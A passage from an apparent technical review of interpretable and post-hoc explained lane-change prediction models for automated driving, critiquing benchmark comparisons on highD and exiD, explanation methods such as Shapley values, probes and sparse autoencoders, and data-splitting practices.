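corrected log-likelihood = original log-likelihood + correction

Each correction to the table lies between −3 and 3, and each correction to a log-likelihood lies between −2 and 2.

An invented example shows how much these corrections can change the result. The starting estimate for the lorry is again 90% keep, 8% left and 2% right. From one frame to the next, a driver sticks with the same intention 98% of the time and switches to each of the others 1% of the time. The new measurement has a likelihood of 0.3 under keeping, 0.6 under a left change and 0.1 under a right change. The filter alone then gives 83% keep and 16% left. If the network corrects the keep-to-left entry by 1, raises the log-likelihood of a left change by 1 and lowers the other two by 0.5, the result is 45% keep and 55% left.

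Those corrections are well inside the limits. At the limits, the network could turn a 1% chance of switching from keep to left into 99%, and multiply the likelihood of left relative to keep by 55. Very clear evidence from the vehicle's movement could still outweigh corrections that large, because the likelihoods from the Kalman filters are not limited.

The table shows macro F1 on highD for four versions of the system and two of the rivals in the comparison.

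| Model | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter without the network | 0.534 | 0.543 | 0.449 | 0.508 |
| Network corrects transitions only | 0.958 | 0.940 | 0.843 | 0.913 |
| Network corrects likelihoods only | 0.960 | 0.950 | 0.877 | 0.929 |
| DNC-IMM (both corrections) | 0.973 | 0.957 | 0.880 | 0.937 |
| Hidden Markov model by Liu and colleagues | 0.728 | 0.774 | 0.598 | 0.700 |
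| Shi and colleagues, as Byun and Kong list them | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.879 | 0.938 |

Without the network, the filter is biased towards predicting lane keeping and performs poorly. Either set of corrections alone brings nearly all of the improvement. The ability to tell manoeuvres apart therefore seems to come mostly from the network, while the filter mostly turns the network's output into a smooth sequence of probabilities.

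The resulting model is only partly interpretable. If the car brakes for a lorry that stays in its lane, an engineer can see whether the Kalman filters or the corrections raised the probability of a left lane change. This is useful, and an ordinary neural classifier doesn't offer it. But if the corrections were to blame, the engineer can trace the error no further than the network that produced them, where a single layer from 186 inputs to 64 outputs would alone have 11,968 parameters.

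The corrected transition table is also harder to check against recordings than a plain filter's fixed one. Byun and Kong train the network to make the final probabilities right, with only a weak penalty on large corrections to the table. A corrected entry of 30% might therefore be a poor estimate of how often drivers switch and still help the system reach the right answer. A stronger penalty during training discourages the network from predicting a change into a lane that doesn't exist, but doesn't guarantee that it never will.

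The difference between 0.508 and 0.937 doesn't measure how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up. Byun and Kong got the lower score by removing the network from their system, and they describe no separate tuning to help the remaining filter work alone. The hidden Markov model by Liu and colleagues, from the same family as the filter by Kılınç and colleagues, scored considerably higher, at 0.700. Byun and Kong also didn't test the network without the filter, so their results don't show whether the filter lowers accuracy. If a plain classifier with the same 186 inputs scored 0.95, the filter would be lowering the score by about one point, but if it scored 0.93, the filter wouldn't be lowering it at all.

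### Why the best rival's scores are uncertain

DNC-IMM's mean score is a tenth of a point behind that of its closest rival, Shi and colleagues' model, which scores 0.938. But their own paper reports macro F1 scores of 0.936, 0.913 and 0.876 on highD, a mean of 0.908. On those figures, DNC-IMM would lead by almost three points.

The most likely explanation is that Byun and Kong retrained the rival model on their own data, but they don't say so. They divided highD by recording, with 43 for training, five for validation and 12 for testing. Shi and colleagues divided it by location, training on four sites and testing on two others. Testing at new sites is usually harder. highD's 60 recordings come from only six sites, so dividing by recording can easily put the same stretch of road in both training and testing, and a model may benefit from having trained on that road's lane layout and typical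 speeds.

The two papers also define the prediction horizon differently, since Shi and colleagues count any lane change within the stated time. If Byun and Kong retrained the model, their table is a reasonable comparison but has little to do with the published scores. Otherwise, the ranking means very little. In either case, DNC-IMM's lead of 0.002 at two and three seconds is far too small to show that one approach is better, as is the lead of 0.001 in the other direction.

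### Boosted trees and physical features

Shi and colleagues compared boosted decision trees with an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes/no questions, such as whether the sideways speed exceeds 0.3 m/s, and each path ends in a number. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each reducing the errors that remain. The model adds the trees' numbers to get a score for each manoeuvre, then uses a softmax to convert the scores to probabilities.

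Both models received many hand-designed physical features, so the comparison was fairly even in that respect. For highD, the trees had 99 features, including 27 raw measurements and 72 features derived from them, such as time headway and time to collision. The LSTM received a similar set for every frame. Shi and colleagues tuned both models with the same kind of automatic search. The table gives macro F1 at sites the models were not trained on.

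| Dataset | Horizon | Boosted trees | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| highD | 1 s | 0.936 | 0.916 |
| highD | 2 s | 0.913 | 0.885 |
| highD | 3 s | 0.876 | 0.843 |
| exiD | 1 s | 0.900 | 0.770 |
| exiD | 2 s | 0.834 | 0.723 |
| exiD | 3 s | 0.782 | 0.688 |

The trees scored higher everywhere, by two to three points on straight motorway and by 9 to 13 points around the ramps in exiD, so more complicated traffic did not favour the neural network here. Shi and colleagues caution that they chose a small LSTM for efficiency and that a larger network might have done better. They also appear to have chosen the length of driving history for each model by its results at the test sites, which would inflate all the scores somewhat.

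At first sight this looks like a victory for interpretability, and Shi and colleagues do describe their approach as structurally simple. But Rudin lists boosted trees next to deep neural networks as complex classifiers, and I think it's clear why once the trees are counted. An ensemble might well have 100 trees for each of the three manoeuvres, with 30 end points per tree. Every prediction is then a sum over 300 paths, chosen from 9,000. A person can follow any one path, but not work out from all of them what the model would do if the lorry were two metres closer. (A program can formally verify some tree models, which is a different matter from a person being able to read them.)

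The readable part of this model is its features. Shi and colleagues call a gap "safe" if it is more than two standard deviations above the average gap at the moment of a lane change. On highD, those averages are between 55 and 84 metres and the standard deviations are at least 48 metres, so a gap has to exceed 150 metres to count as safe. Most drivers in the recordings evidently changed lane with much less. Another feature, closing gap time, divides the distance to a neighbour by the absolute speed difference. If a car is 40 metres ahead, the result is 8 seconds whether that car is 5 m/s slower or 5 m/s faster, although the gap closes only if the car is slower.

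Neither definition necessarily harms the predictions, because the trees can also use the raw gaps and speeds. But an engineer can find both problems by reading two formulas, correct them and retrain the model. Rudin credits this process for her team's gains in New York, and it works even when the model that uses the features is opaque. Shi and colleagues also constrained the trees so that more safe gaps can only raise the predicted chance of a lane change, a relationship an engineer can rely on without reading the trees.

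So the study supports half of Rudin's argument: with meaningful features, a neural network had no advantage over an older method. Shi and colleagues did not test a short rule list or a logistic regression, so it is unknown whether either would have matched the trees.

In a follow-up called TPI-AI, Shi and colleagues combined the two approaches. An LSTM summarises the vehicle's recent movement in a list of numbers, and boosted trees use that list along with 243 physical features for highD or 264 for exiD. This makes the model harder to interpret, since the trees can now base decisions on numbers that have no names. The paper's figures conflict, so it's difficult to tell what the change achieved. For three seconds ahead on highD, the abstract gives the combined model a macro F1 of 0.835. The introduction gives 0.782 for trees alone, which would make the combination better, but the results section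 gives 0.876, which would make it worse. The table meant for the combined model repeats the LSTM's scores exactly. The figures consistently favour the combination only at one second, by 0.956 to 0.936 on highD and 0.925 to 0.900 on exiD.

### Plain statements inside a video network

Video is a harder test for interpretable models. Karuppasamy and colleagues built a concept bottleneck into their video network. This is a layer of 17 plain statements, such as "road is clear ahead on the left lane". The network scores each statement, and the final layer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each manoeuvre. An engineer can read those weights, or change a score by hand to see whether the prediction changes.

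The labels for the statements came from annotators, who watched each clip and chose the reasons that seemed to fit the manoeuvre. An accurate statement is therefore one that agrees with the annotators, who may not have known what the driver was thinking. During training, the network minimises a combined loss:

manoeuvre loss + λ × sum of the losses for the 17 statements

This λ sets how much the statements matter. Karuppasamy and colleagues tried the bottleneck with three existing video networks, and also with two of them plus token merging, an extra step that groups similar parts of the video across frames. All figures are percentages of correct predictions.

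| Video network | Manoeuvre, no bottleneck | Manoeuvre, with bottleneck | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 74.8 | 74.1 | 25.3 |
| VideoMAE | 72.5 | 67.0 | 24.2 |
| MViTv2 | 64.0 | 63.3 | 25.4 |
| I3D with token merging | not reported | 73.2 | 28.3 |
| MViTv2 with token merging | not reported | 69.7 | 31.2 |

The bottleneck lowers accuracy by anywhere from less than one point to 5.5 points, depending on the network. The small differences may be chance. Karuppasamy and colleagues set aside 10% of their 1,568 clips for testing and 20% for validation, so a difference of 0.7 points is one or two clips. MViTv2 did better with both the bottleneck and token merging than it had without a bottleneck, but there is no result for token merging alone to show how much of the gain came from it.

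Adding the driver's gaze made a larger difference than the bottleneck did. Without gaze data, the I3D model correctly predicted 68.1% of manoeuvres and 8.8% of explanatory statements. With a cropped view of what the driver was looking at, those figures rose to 74.1% and 26.4%.

The bigger problem is that the statements are usually wrong. The model with the highest statement accuracy, 31.2%, predicts 69.7% of manoeuvres correctly, so in at least 38.5% of clips it gets the manoeuvre right and the statements wrong. Statement accuracy is probably a strict measure that counts a clip as correct only if the whole set of statements is right. The same model's F1 score pooled over all statements, a more forgiving measure, is 49.1%. Some statements are also very rare, such as the one about approaching an intersection with a green light, which appears only twice among the right turns.

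Varying λ reveals something more worrying. These results are for I3D with token merging:

| λ | Manoeuvre accuracy | Statement accuracy | Statement macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.1% | 0% | 8.0% |
| 0.01 | 71.1% | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | 74.3% | 5.7% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 30.0% | 22.6% |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 increases statement accuracy by 24 points and lowers manoeuvre accuracy by four, which is about as direct a measurement of the trade-off as this field has. The model predicts manoeuvres best when λ is 0.1, where its statements are almost always wrong. With λ at 0, nothing in training connects the 17 scores to their statements, yet the model still gets 72.1% of manoeuvres right, so the scores can evidently carry enough information to predict a manoeuvre whatever their labels are.

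That makes the final layer less informative than it appears. A high score for "road is clear ahead on the left lane" might actually reflect the driver's gaze or the curve of the road. But if that score has a large weight for a left lane change, an engineer would naturally conclude that the model predicted the change because the lane was clear. Raising λ reduces this risk but can't have removed it, since statement accuracy is about 30%. The model does use these scores to make its prediction, unlike an explanation that a separate method adds after training, but engineers still need to test whether each score measures what it is named for before relying on it.

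### What a fair comparison needs

None of the three studies compares a well-tuned black box with a well-tuned model that a person can read in full. The most useful addition would be a few simple models, such as a logistic regression, a decision tree with perhaps 20 leaves, and Kılınç and colleagues' baseline rule, which predicts a lane change whenever sideways speed exceeds a threshold.

Every model in the comparison should get the same features. If a neural network uses the surrounding traffic and a simple rule uses only sideways speed, the difference in accuracy reflects both the information and the model. The simple models should also get derived features such as time to collision, because a logistic regression can't calculate it from a gap and a speed difference, whereas a neural network can approximate it.

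Researchers should also divide the data the same way for every model, preferably by site, and use the same definition of the prediction horizon. They should use validation data to choose settings such as the length of driving history, and use the test sites only once. Equal tuning effort matters just as much, and the simplest way to ensure it is to give each model the same number of trials in an automatic search. Repeating the training with different random starting weights would show whether a half-point lead is more than luck.

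Researchers should test interpretability separately and choose the test before they see the results. They could show engineers a model and ask them to predict its output in new situations, or plant an error, such as a reversed sign in one feature, and measure how many engineers find it and how long they take. Engineers might easily find an error in DNC-IMM's transition table but struggle to find one in its network. For a concept bottleneck, researchers should also check that its statements are true and that correcting a false one improves the prediction.

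Several of these models have a setting that trades readability for flexibility: the limits on DNC-IMM's corrections, the number of boosted trees, or the weight on the bottleneck's statements. Only Karuppasamy and colleagues report results for different values of their setting. If macro F1 barely changed when Byun and Kong halved their limits, DNC-IMM could rely more on the filter's own calculations and perform almost as well.

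Rudin makes two proposals that would require comparing black boxes with interpretable models. The stronger would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. For a lane-change model trained on highD, complying with the weaker proposal could be as simple as fitting a logistic regression to the same 99 features and publishing its accuracy.

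## Can a black-box intent model be explained after it is trained?

Some developers will use a black box even if an interpretable model is nearly as accurate, because they want a few more points of accuracy or because their input is video. A separate method can then produce a post-hoc explanation, an account of why the trained model made a particular prediction. Rudin argues that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, since one that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to the model. The most important quality of an explanation is faithfulness, the degree to which it describes what actually determined the output. An engineer can't judge faithfulness by how sensible the explanation sounds.

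### Shapley values

The least intrusive methods only vary a model's inputs and record its outputs. Shapley values are a popular example. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among the players. When applied to a model, they divide the difference between its prediction and a starting value, usually the average prediction, among the inputs.

Suppose a model estimates the chance that a lorry will move left from two inputs, with these invented results:

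| Inputs known | Predicted chance of a left change |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| The lorry is moving sideways | 40% |
| There is a slow vehicle ahead | 20% |
| Both | 80% |

An input's Shapley value is the average change in the model's prediction when that input is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. Sideways movement adds 30 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its value is 45. The slow vehicle adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its value is 25. The two values add up to the 70-point difference between 10% and 80%. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) calls this property local accuracy. Local accuracy alone doesn't justify the split between the two inputs, because values of 60 and 10 would also add up to 70.

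Most models can't run with an input missing, so the program fills the gap with values from recordings and averages the results. How it chooses those values can change which inputs get credit. The earlier lorry model uses only sideways movement, giving a 98% chance of a lane change if the lorry is moving sideways and 2% if it isn't. Suppose that 10% of the recorded lorries were both moving sideways and close to the line, and the rest were neither. The average prediction is then 11.6%. The observational variant fills in values only from recordings that match the known input. Every lorry close to the line was also moving sideways, so closeness alone already gives 98%, and it gets 43 points of credit although the model never uses it. The interventional variant draws sideways movement from all the recordings, so closeness gets no credit. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*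 (2026) points out that only the interventional variant guarantees zero credit for an ignored input. However, this variant also runs the model on lorries moving sideways far from the line, which the recordings don't contain.

The starting value for a Shapley explanation is also a choice. *Explaining a Machine-Learning Lane Change Model With Maximum Entropy Shapley Values* (2023) explains a boosted-tree model by starting from maximum uncertainty instead of the average prediction. With three equally likely manoeuvres, each would start at 33%, so a prediction of 80% would leave 47 percentage points to divide among the inputs, compared with 70 if the average prediction were 10%. The study uses its explanations to trace wrong predictions to either defects in the model or a shortage of similar samples, which need different fixes.

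A Shapley value also doesn't measure how the prediction would change if the input changed. For a linear model, the interventional Shapley value is the input's weight times how far the input is above its average (negative if below). If a model's score falls by 0.01 for every extra metre of gap, and a lorry has a gap of 40 metres, the gap contributes +0.2 when the average gap is 60 metres and −0.1 when it is 30. In both cases a shorter gap would raise the score. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives a non-linear example of the same reversal. An auditor can therefore use Shapley values to find which inputs set a prediction apart from a stated set of reference cases, but should rerun the model to find out how a gap one metre shorter would change the score.

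Exact Shapley values require a prediction for every combination of inputs, which for 36 inputs is 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) treats each surrounding road user as one input, so eight neighbours give only 256 combinations. It measures how much each road user improves or worsens a motion prediction model's accuracy. An earlier study, *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021), found that existing models on popular benchmarks made no use of interactions between road users. That is a serious fault in a model meant to anticipate a lorry pulling out to pass a slower one, and a low displacement error could hide it.

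### Relevance propagation and attention weights

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through a network, starting with the score of the predicted manoeuvre. It divides that score among the units in the layer below according to how much each contributed. If one unit contributed 3 and another contributed 1, they receive three quarters and one quarter of the score. The process repeats layer by layer until it reaches the inputs.

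In *Explainable Online Lane Change Predictions on a Digital Twin*, Wehner, Powlesland and colleagues (2022) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to an LSTM that predicts lane changes within 2.5 seconds, using live data from cameras along the motorway between Munich and its airport. The network takes 196 inputs, made up of seven measurements of each of seven vehicles at four moments. Their program combines the inputs' relevance values into two per vehicle, one for its movement and one for its position, and shows the driver the three largest.

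An LSTM contains gates, which multiply a signal to let more or less of it through. The rule Wehner and colleagues use gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. If a fast car in the left lane affected the prediction only by closing a gate to block the signal for a left lane change, the car would receive no relevance even though it determined the prediction.

Wehner and colleagues tested faithfulness by deletion on 2,315 cases. For the cases the network classified correctly, they hid items one at a time in order of relevance, measuring accuracy after each. If an explanation is faithful, accuracy should fall faster than when items are hidden at random. Integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each input as the inputs move from a neutral baseline to their real values, did best. Relevance propagation with a new rule for the network's normalisation step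 came next. With an older rule for that step, it did worse than random deletion after nine items. They chose relevance propagation with the new rule for the display because it was about ten times faster and they consider its faithfulness comparable. An auditor can accept such a display as a rough guide to which vehicles mattered, provided the developer has run the deletion test on the same network with the same rules.

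Attention weights need no extra computation, because a network with attention already calculates them to make its prediction. In *Attention-based Lane Change Prediction*, Scheel, Nagaraja and colleagues (2019) built a network that weights five groups of inputs: the target vehicle, its own lane, the lane to its left, the lane to its right, and the road layout. They warn that the size of a weight can mislead, because the groups have different scales. A weight of 0.8 on an input of 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on an input of 5 contributes 1. So they calculate how much the predicted manoeuvre's score would change if each weight changed slightly.

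In one example, researchers took a real left lane change and altered the position of the car ahead. When that car was close, the "own lane" group counted strongly against lane keeping and in favour of moving left. When they removed the car, the group's contribution reversed. This comparison is more convincing than showing the weights for a single scene, because only the car ahead changed between the two versions.

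The inputs also reach the output by a second route, through LSTMs that bypass the attention layer. During training, Scheel and colleagues randomly switched off one route or the other so that the network would learn to use both. A large attention effect therefore shows that the prediction is sensitive to that group of inputs, but a group with a small effect may still affect the prediction through the second route.

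### Reasons written by a language model

In *LC-LLM*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight language model. The prompt describes in words the road, the target vehicle's last two seconds of movement and the vehicles around it. The model then generates written reasons, followed by the predicted intention and a four-second path. In one example, the reasons are a slower lorry ahead and a free left lane, and the prediction is that the driver will move left to overtake. Between three and four seconds before a lane change, the model reached a macro F1 of 93.0% on highD with balanced classes, compared with 79.0% for a transformer that Peng and colleagues retrained.

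A program generated the reasons in the training data. It marked the lane ahead as blocked if the vehicle there was slower than the target, and marked sideways movement as notable above 1.5 km/h. It then assigned one of eight behaviours, with access to what the driver had done. It labelled a left lane change from behind a slower vehicle as overtaking, and a left change that fitted neither of its two explanations as "irregular". The language model therefore learned to write reasons that a set of rules had assigned after each manoeuvre.

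Peng and colleagues checked the written reasons by hand in 100 cases. They deducted 10 points for each wrong, missing or extra feature and 50 for a wrong behaviour, and the average score was 97.2 out of 100. This score measures how well the reasons match the program's labels, not whether the reasons determined the predictions.

Suppose the model has learned that a slight drift to the left in the last two seconds nearly always precedes a left lane change. It could base its prediction on the drift but write that the lane ahead is blocked, because that explanation accompanied most left lane changes in training. The explanation would be true of the road and match the label, but the prediction would stay the same if the vehicle ahead sped up. This could happen even if the model wrote its reasons before its prediction, because the drift is in the prompt throughout.

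An engineer could check whether the blocked lane led to the prediction with two simple tests: changing only the speed of the vehicle ahead in the prompt, or replacing "blocked" with "free" in the written reasons before the model produces its answer. If neither changes the prediction, the blocked lane wasn't the reason for it. Peng and colleagues' interpretability study consists of example scenes and the hand-scored reasons, and includes neither test. They did find that training on reasons improved the predicted paths on average, but that doesn't validate any particular reason.

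Another approach analyses the model's input instead of its written explanation. *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Traffic Crash Pattern Prediction and Safety Interventions* (2025) calculates a Shapley value for each sentence of a language model's input. The model in that study predicts crashes, but the same calculation would measure how much the sentence about the slower lorry contributed to a lane-change prediction. Until a developer has run a check like this, an auditor should treat the model's written reason as a hypothesis.

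### Causal chains

Scores for separate inputs can hide how the inputs depend on each other. Time to collision, for example, depends on both the gap and the closing speed, so a high score for it leaves open why it was short. Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving*, address this with a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The graph makes the predictions itself, so its explanations aren't strictly post hoc. They built it from highD in four steps:

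1. They converted the measurements into 47 variables with values in words, such as "critical" for a time to collision below four seconds.
2. They ruled out impossible arrows, such as one from the future manoeuvre to the present traffic.
3. An algorithm learned which of the remaining arrows fit the recordings, along with a neural network for each variable that gives its probabilities from the variables pointing to it.
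4. For each prediction, a program traces the arrows backwards and keeps those where the observed cause makes the observed effect more likely.

The measure in the last step is:

lift = P(effect, if the cause is set to its observed state) − P(effect)

In one worked illustration, setting the time to collision to "critical" raises the probability of a left lane change from 24% to 43%. Setting the relative speed to "much faster" raises the probability of a critical time to collision from 18% to 62%. The resulting explanation is that the vehicle is much faster than the one ahead, which makes the time to collision critical and leads to a left lane change.

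The model predicts well, with a macro F1 above 95% on balanced classes in each of the last three seconds before the manoeuvre and 80.9% between four and five seconds ahead. But only the last arrow in each chain describes how the model reaches its prediction, while the earlier arrows are claims about traffic. The manoeuvre's probability depends on the variables that point directly to it, all of which have already been measured. In one of the published examples, the chain starts with the speed limit, which supports a high speed, and continues to a left lane change. If the speed limit changed but the variables pointing directly to the manoeuvre did not, the prediction would stay the same.

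The lifts are also averages over all traffic. A critical time to collision gets the same lift towards a left lane change whether the left lane is empty or full, even though the prediction can take into account both the time to collision and the traffic in that lane.

Manzour and colleagues don't claim to have established real-world causes, and one of their largest effects shows why. Changing sideways speed from "centred" to "moving right" raises the probability of a lane change by 0.498. A vehicle moving right is usually already changing lane, so the movement reflects the driver's intention rather than causing it.

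The robustness checks can't show whether the estimated effect is causal. Replacing sideways speed with random values reduced the effect to −0.001, and adding a random common cause left it at 0.501. These results make a faulty estimation procedure less likely. But a correlation produced by an unmeasured cause would pass both checks, because random values would remove that correlation too, and adding a random variable doesn't control for the missing cause.

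A further test covered the seconds before any sideways movement began. In that period, sideways speed and acceleration had estimated effects of only 0.07 to 0.09, and a second model trained without them scored 78.1% in the last second, compared with 78.5% for the first. This agrees with the analysis, but the first model may still have used the two variables, because retraining lets other variables take their place. An auditor can use the graph to look for arrows that make no sense and effects with the wrong sign.

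### Probes and control vectors

Other methods examine a network's hidden states, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) studied three motion-prediction transformers whose hidden states each contain 128 numbers. They trained linear probes, small classifiers that use weighted sums of those numbers to identify a property such as speed, acceleration, direction or type of road user. Training a probe doesn't change the network.

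A probe of a network trained on Waymo's motion dataset sorted speed into four classes with 94.5% accuracy. This shows that information about speed is easy to extract from the network, which is hardly surprising because speed is one of its inputs. A probe can also succeed on information that the network's later layers never use.

To see whether the network uses it, Taş and Wagner collected hidden states from fast and slow road users, took the differences between them, and reduced these to a single typical direction, called a control vector. They then added it to the hidden states while the network was making predictions:

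new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × control vector

Adding the speed vector raised road users' predicted speeds, and subtracting the vector lowered them. After Taş and Wagner refined the vector, a strength of −50 reduced the predicted speed by roughly 50%, and the relation between strength and speed was almost linear (R² of 0.984). On a second dataset, the probe was less accurate, at 75.3%, and the unrefined vector changed speed much less predictably (R² of 0.275, compared with 0.969 on Waymo).

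This is better evidence than a probe alone, since changing the hidden state changed the forecast. But a control vector's name may not describe everything it does. The vector for "from pedestrian to vehicle" lies only 6.8 degrees from the vector for acceleration, so adding one is nearly the same as adding the other. Taş and Wagner expected some similarity because vehicles move faster than pedestrians. An auditor who relied on the name could still conclude that the vector had changed the network's classification of a road user, when it had mostly made the network predict that the road user would speed up. In another example, increasing a car's speed also changed its predicted route.

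They also used the speed vector to correct a mismatch they had deliberately created by halving the future speeds in the Waymo test data. Subtracting the vector reduced the average error of the closest of six forecasts from 3.27 metres to 1.17 metres. They knew the size of the mismatch in advance, but that information wouldn't be available to a car on the road.

### Planners with no intent output

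These methods matter more for end-to-end systems, which convert camera images directly into a path for the car. Such a system may have no separate estimate of what other drivers intend, so an engineer has nothing to compare with what those drivers did. If the car fails to slow for the drifting lorry, the engineer can't tell whether the system failed to predict the lane change or predicted it and responded badly. Companies such as Wayve already run learned end-to-end systems on public roads, as Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*.

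Gagvani and colleagues built a small planner that takes in one image from the front camera, four seconds of the car's motion, and its route intent (straight, left or right). The planner combines these into a hidden state of 384 numbers, uses that state to generate 50 possible paths, and picks one.

A single number in a hidden state often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate them. It converts the hidden state into a list of features, only a few of which can be active at once, and then reconstructs the hidden state from those features. Training minimises the reconstruction error. In this case there were 384 features, with at most 24 active at a time.

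Gagvani and colleagues grouped the features that tended to be active together and found four main clusters: slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. The most active cluster matched the route intent in 98.3% of scenes (99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right). Route intent is one of the planner's inputs, so this result shows that the planner's last layers retain an instruction it received at the start. The intent is also the car's own, so the clusters don't show what other drivers intend to do.

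A test of how much the features depend on the camera ran 9,000 images through the planner, each with all three route intents and two histories, one with the car stopped and one with it moving steadily.

| Source of variation in the features | Share |
|---|---|
| Route intent alone | 26.1% |
| The car's past motion alone | 24.0% |
| Route intent and past motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
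| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |

So the image is involved in about a third of the variation, and the planner does more than copy its other inputs forward. The shares depend on the histories used in the test. This test compared a stopped car with a moving one, and the image's share would have been larger if the two histories had been more similar.

They also edited images while keeping the other inputs fixed. In one scene, changing a green traffic light to red strongly altered a few features and changed the planned path from driving on to stopping. The image editor sometimes made other changes too, in one case adding a stop sign and deleting some parked cars.

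Next they steered the planner by increasing one feature at a time. If a feature that responds to red lights also causes braking, increasing it should make the car brake. Across edits that added red lights, stop signs or pedestrians, the effect went in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between the strength of a feature's response to an edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so response strength accounted for only about 3% of the variation in that effect.

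Some individual features did have reliable effects. Increasing feature 137 made the planner brake harder in all 64 scenes where Gagvani and colleagues tested it, yet this feature belongs to the cluster for fast straight driving. An auditor who named it after the scenes in which it is active would get its effect on the car wrong. The test shows that feature 137 can cause braking, at least in recorded scenes, where the planner's output doesn't change what happens next.

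None of the permitted edits involved another vehicle changing lane, so the study doesn't show whether the planner represents other drivers' intentions. A single image doesn't show how fast a vehicle is moving sideways, so the planner could only use clues such as the vehicle's position, its angle to the lane or a lit indicator.

### Testing an explanation

Deletion, the test that Wehner and colleagues used, is the easiest to run but has two weaknesses. If hiding a neighbouring car means setting its measurements to zero, the zeros may represent a stationary car instead of an empty space, and the prediction may change because the input is unusual. Deletion can also miss inputs when either one is enough to produce the prediction. Suppose a model predicts a lane change whenever a lorry is moving sideways or close to the line. If a lorry is doing both, deleting either clue changes nothing, even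 though the prediction depends entirely on the two of them. Deleting inputs in groups helps, as does running the test in reverse. *Super Agents and Confounders* adds road users one at a time in order of their scores. If the ranking is faithful, the predictions should improve quickly at the start.

Another test is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones and generate the explanation again. If the display highlights the nearest vehicle both times, it can't be describing anything the network learned in training, and is probably highlighting that vehicle because its measurements are the most extreme. The test can only expose a bad method, since an explanation may change completely when the weights do and still be wrong. Wehner and colleagues don't report this test.

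The most direct test is to intervene on a feature inside the network, but the feature has to be both increased and decreased. Gagvani and colleagues only increased features, which shows what a feature can do but not whether the planner relies on it in ordinary driving. To establish that the planner stops at red lights because of a certain feature, they would also have to set that feature to zero at a red light and see whether the car drives on. If the car still stops, other features are enough to make it stop.

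An engineer could use the same approach to test whether an end-to-end planner anticipates lane changes. They could train a linear probe on the planner's hidden states to predict whether the vehicle ahead will change lane within three seconds, and compare it with a simple classifier that receives only that vehicle's position. If the probe does no better, the planner probably has no useful estimate of intent, though it could have one that a linear probe can't extract. If the probe does better, the engineer can shift the hidden state in the direction of "will change lane" and check that the planner slows down, then remove that direction in scenes where a lorry pulled out and check that the planner no longer slows in time.

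## What do tests on recorded driving show, and what do they miss?

Developers measure how often a model is wrong by running it on recordings they kept out of training and comparing its predictions with what the drivers did. An explanation of one prediction, however faithful, can't show this. These offline tests are cheap and repeatable, and they put nobody at risk. But the scores depend heavily on how the developer selects and divides the recordings. The car never acts on the predictions during these tests, so a good score is only indirect evidence that the car would drive well.

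### Dividing the recordings

At 25 frames a second, successive frames of the same lorry are almost identical. If a developer shuffles the frames and uses 80% for training and 20% for testing, nearly every test frame has a close copy in the training set. This problem, called data leakage, means a network can score well by memorising individual vehicles, which won't help it with a lorry that wasn't in the training data.

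*An Intention-driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-traffic Environment* may have validated its model on episodes that were also in the training data. The researchers cut 5,295 two-second windows from 307 lane-change episodes in NGSIM, about 17 from each, and used 80% for training and 20% for validation. They kept the proportion of lane changes equal in both sets, but they don't describe keeping each vehicle's windows together. If they divided the windows at random, the chance that none of the other 16 windows from a validation window's episode were in the training set is 0.2¹⁶, or less than one in a hundred billion. The model's accuracy of 96.98% may therefore partly measure how well it recognises episodes it has already seen.

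Kılınç and colleagues avoid this by using each vehicle either for training (12,546 vehicles) or for calibration and testing (5,377). Some overlap can remain, because a lorry in the test set may also be the vehicle ahead of a car in the training set. Dividing by site, as Shi and colleagues did, removes that overlap too. But a result from two of highD's six sites depends on which two are chosen, so it would be worth repeating the test with several of the 15 possible pairs.

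### Manoeuvres, horizons and awkward moments

The model in *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* is 99.2% accurate on highD when predicting three seconds ahead. Its F1 scores for the lane changes themselves are much lower, at 0.83 for left changes and 0.84 for right changes. On exiD they are 0.79 and 0.82.

The horizon can change which model looks better. The same paper compares a transformer with a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the history forwards and backwards. The table gives their macro F1 scores.

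| Dataset | Horizon | Bidirectional LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| highD | 1 s | 0.916 | 0.929 |
| highD | 2 s | 0.885 | 0.883 |
| highD | 3 s | 0.843 | 0.826 |
| exiD | 1 s | 0.770 | 0.853 |
| exiD | 2 s | 0.723 | 0.715 |
| exiD | 3 s | 0.688 | 0.652 |

A developer who tested only at one second would choose the transformer, and one who tested only at three seconds would choose the LSTM.

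Researchers also tend to leave out difficult moments. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* takes its lane-keeping examples only from stable stretches at least five seconds away from any lane change. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion* drops moments followed by more than one lane change within the prediction horizon, because they have no single correct label. Both choices make training cleaner, but a car on the road needs a prediction at every moment, including just after a lane change, when a lorry may still be settling into its new lane. A false-alarm rate measured only on stable driving is probably lower than the rate on the road.

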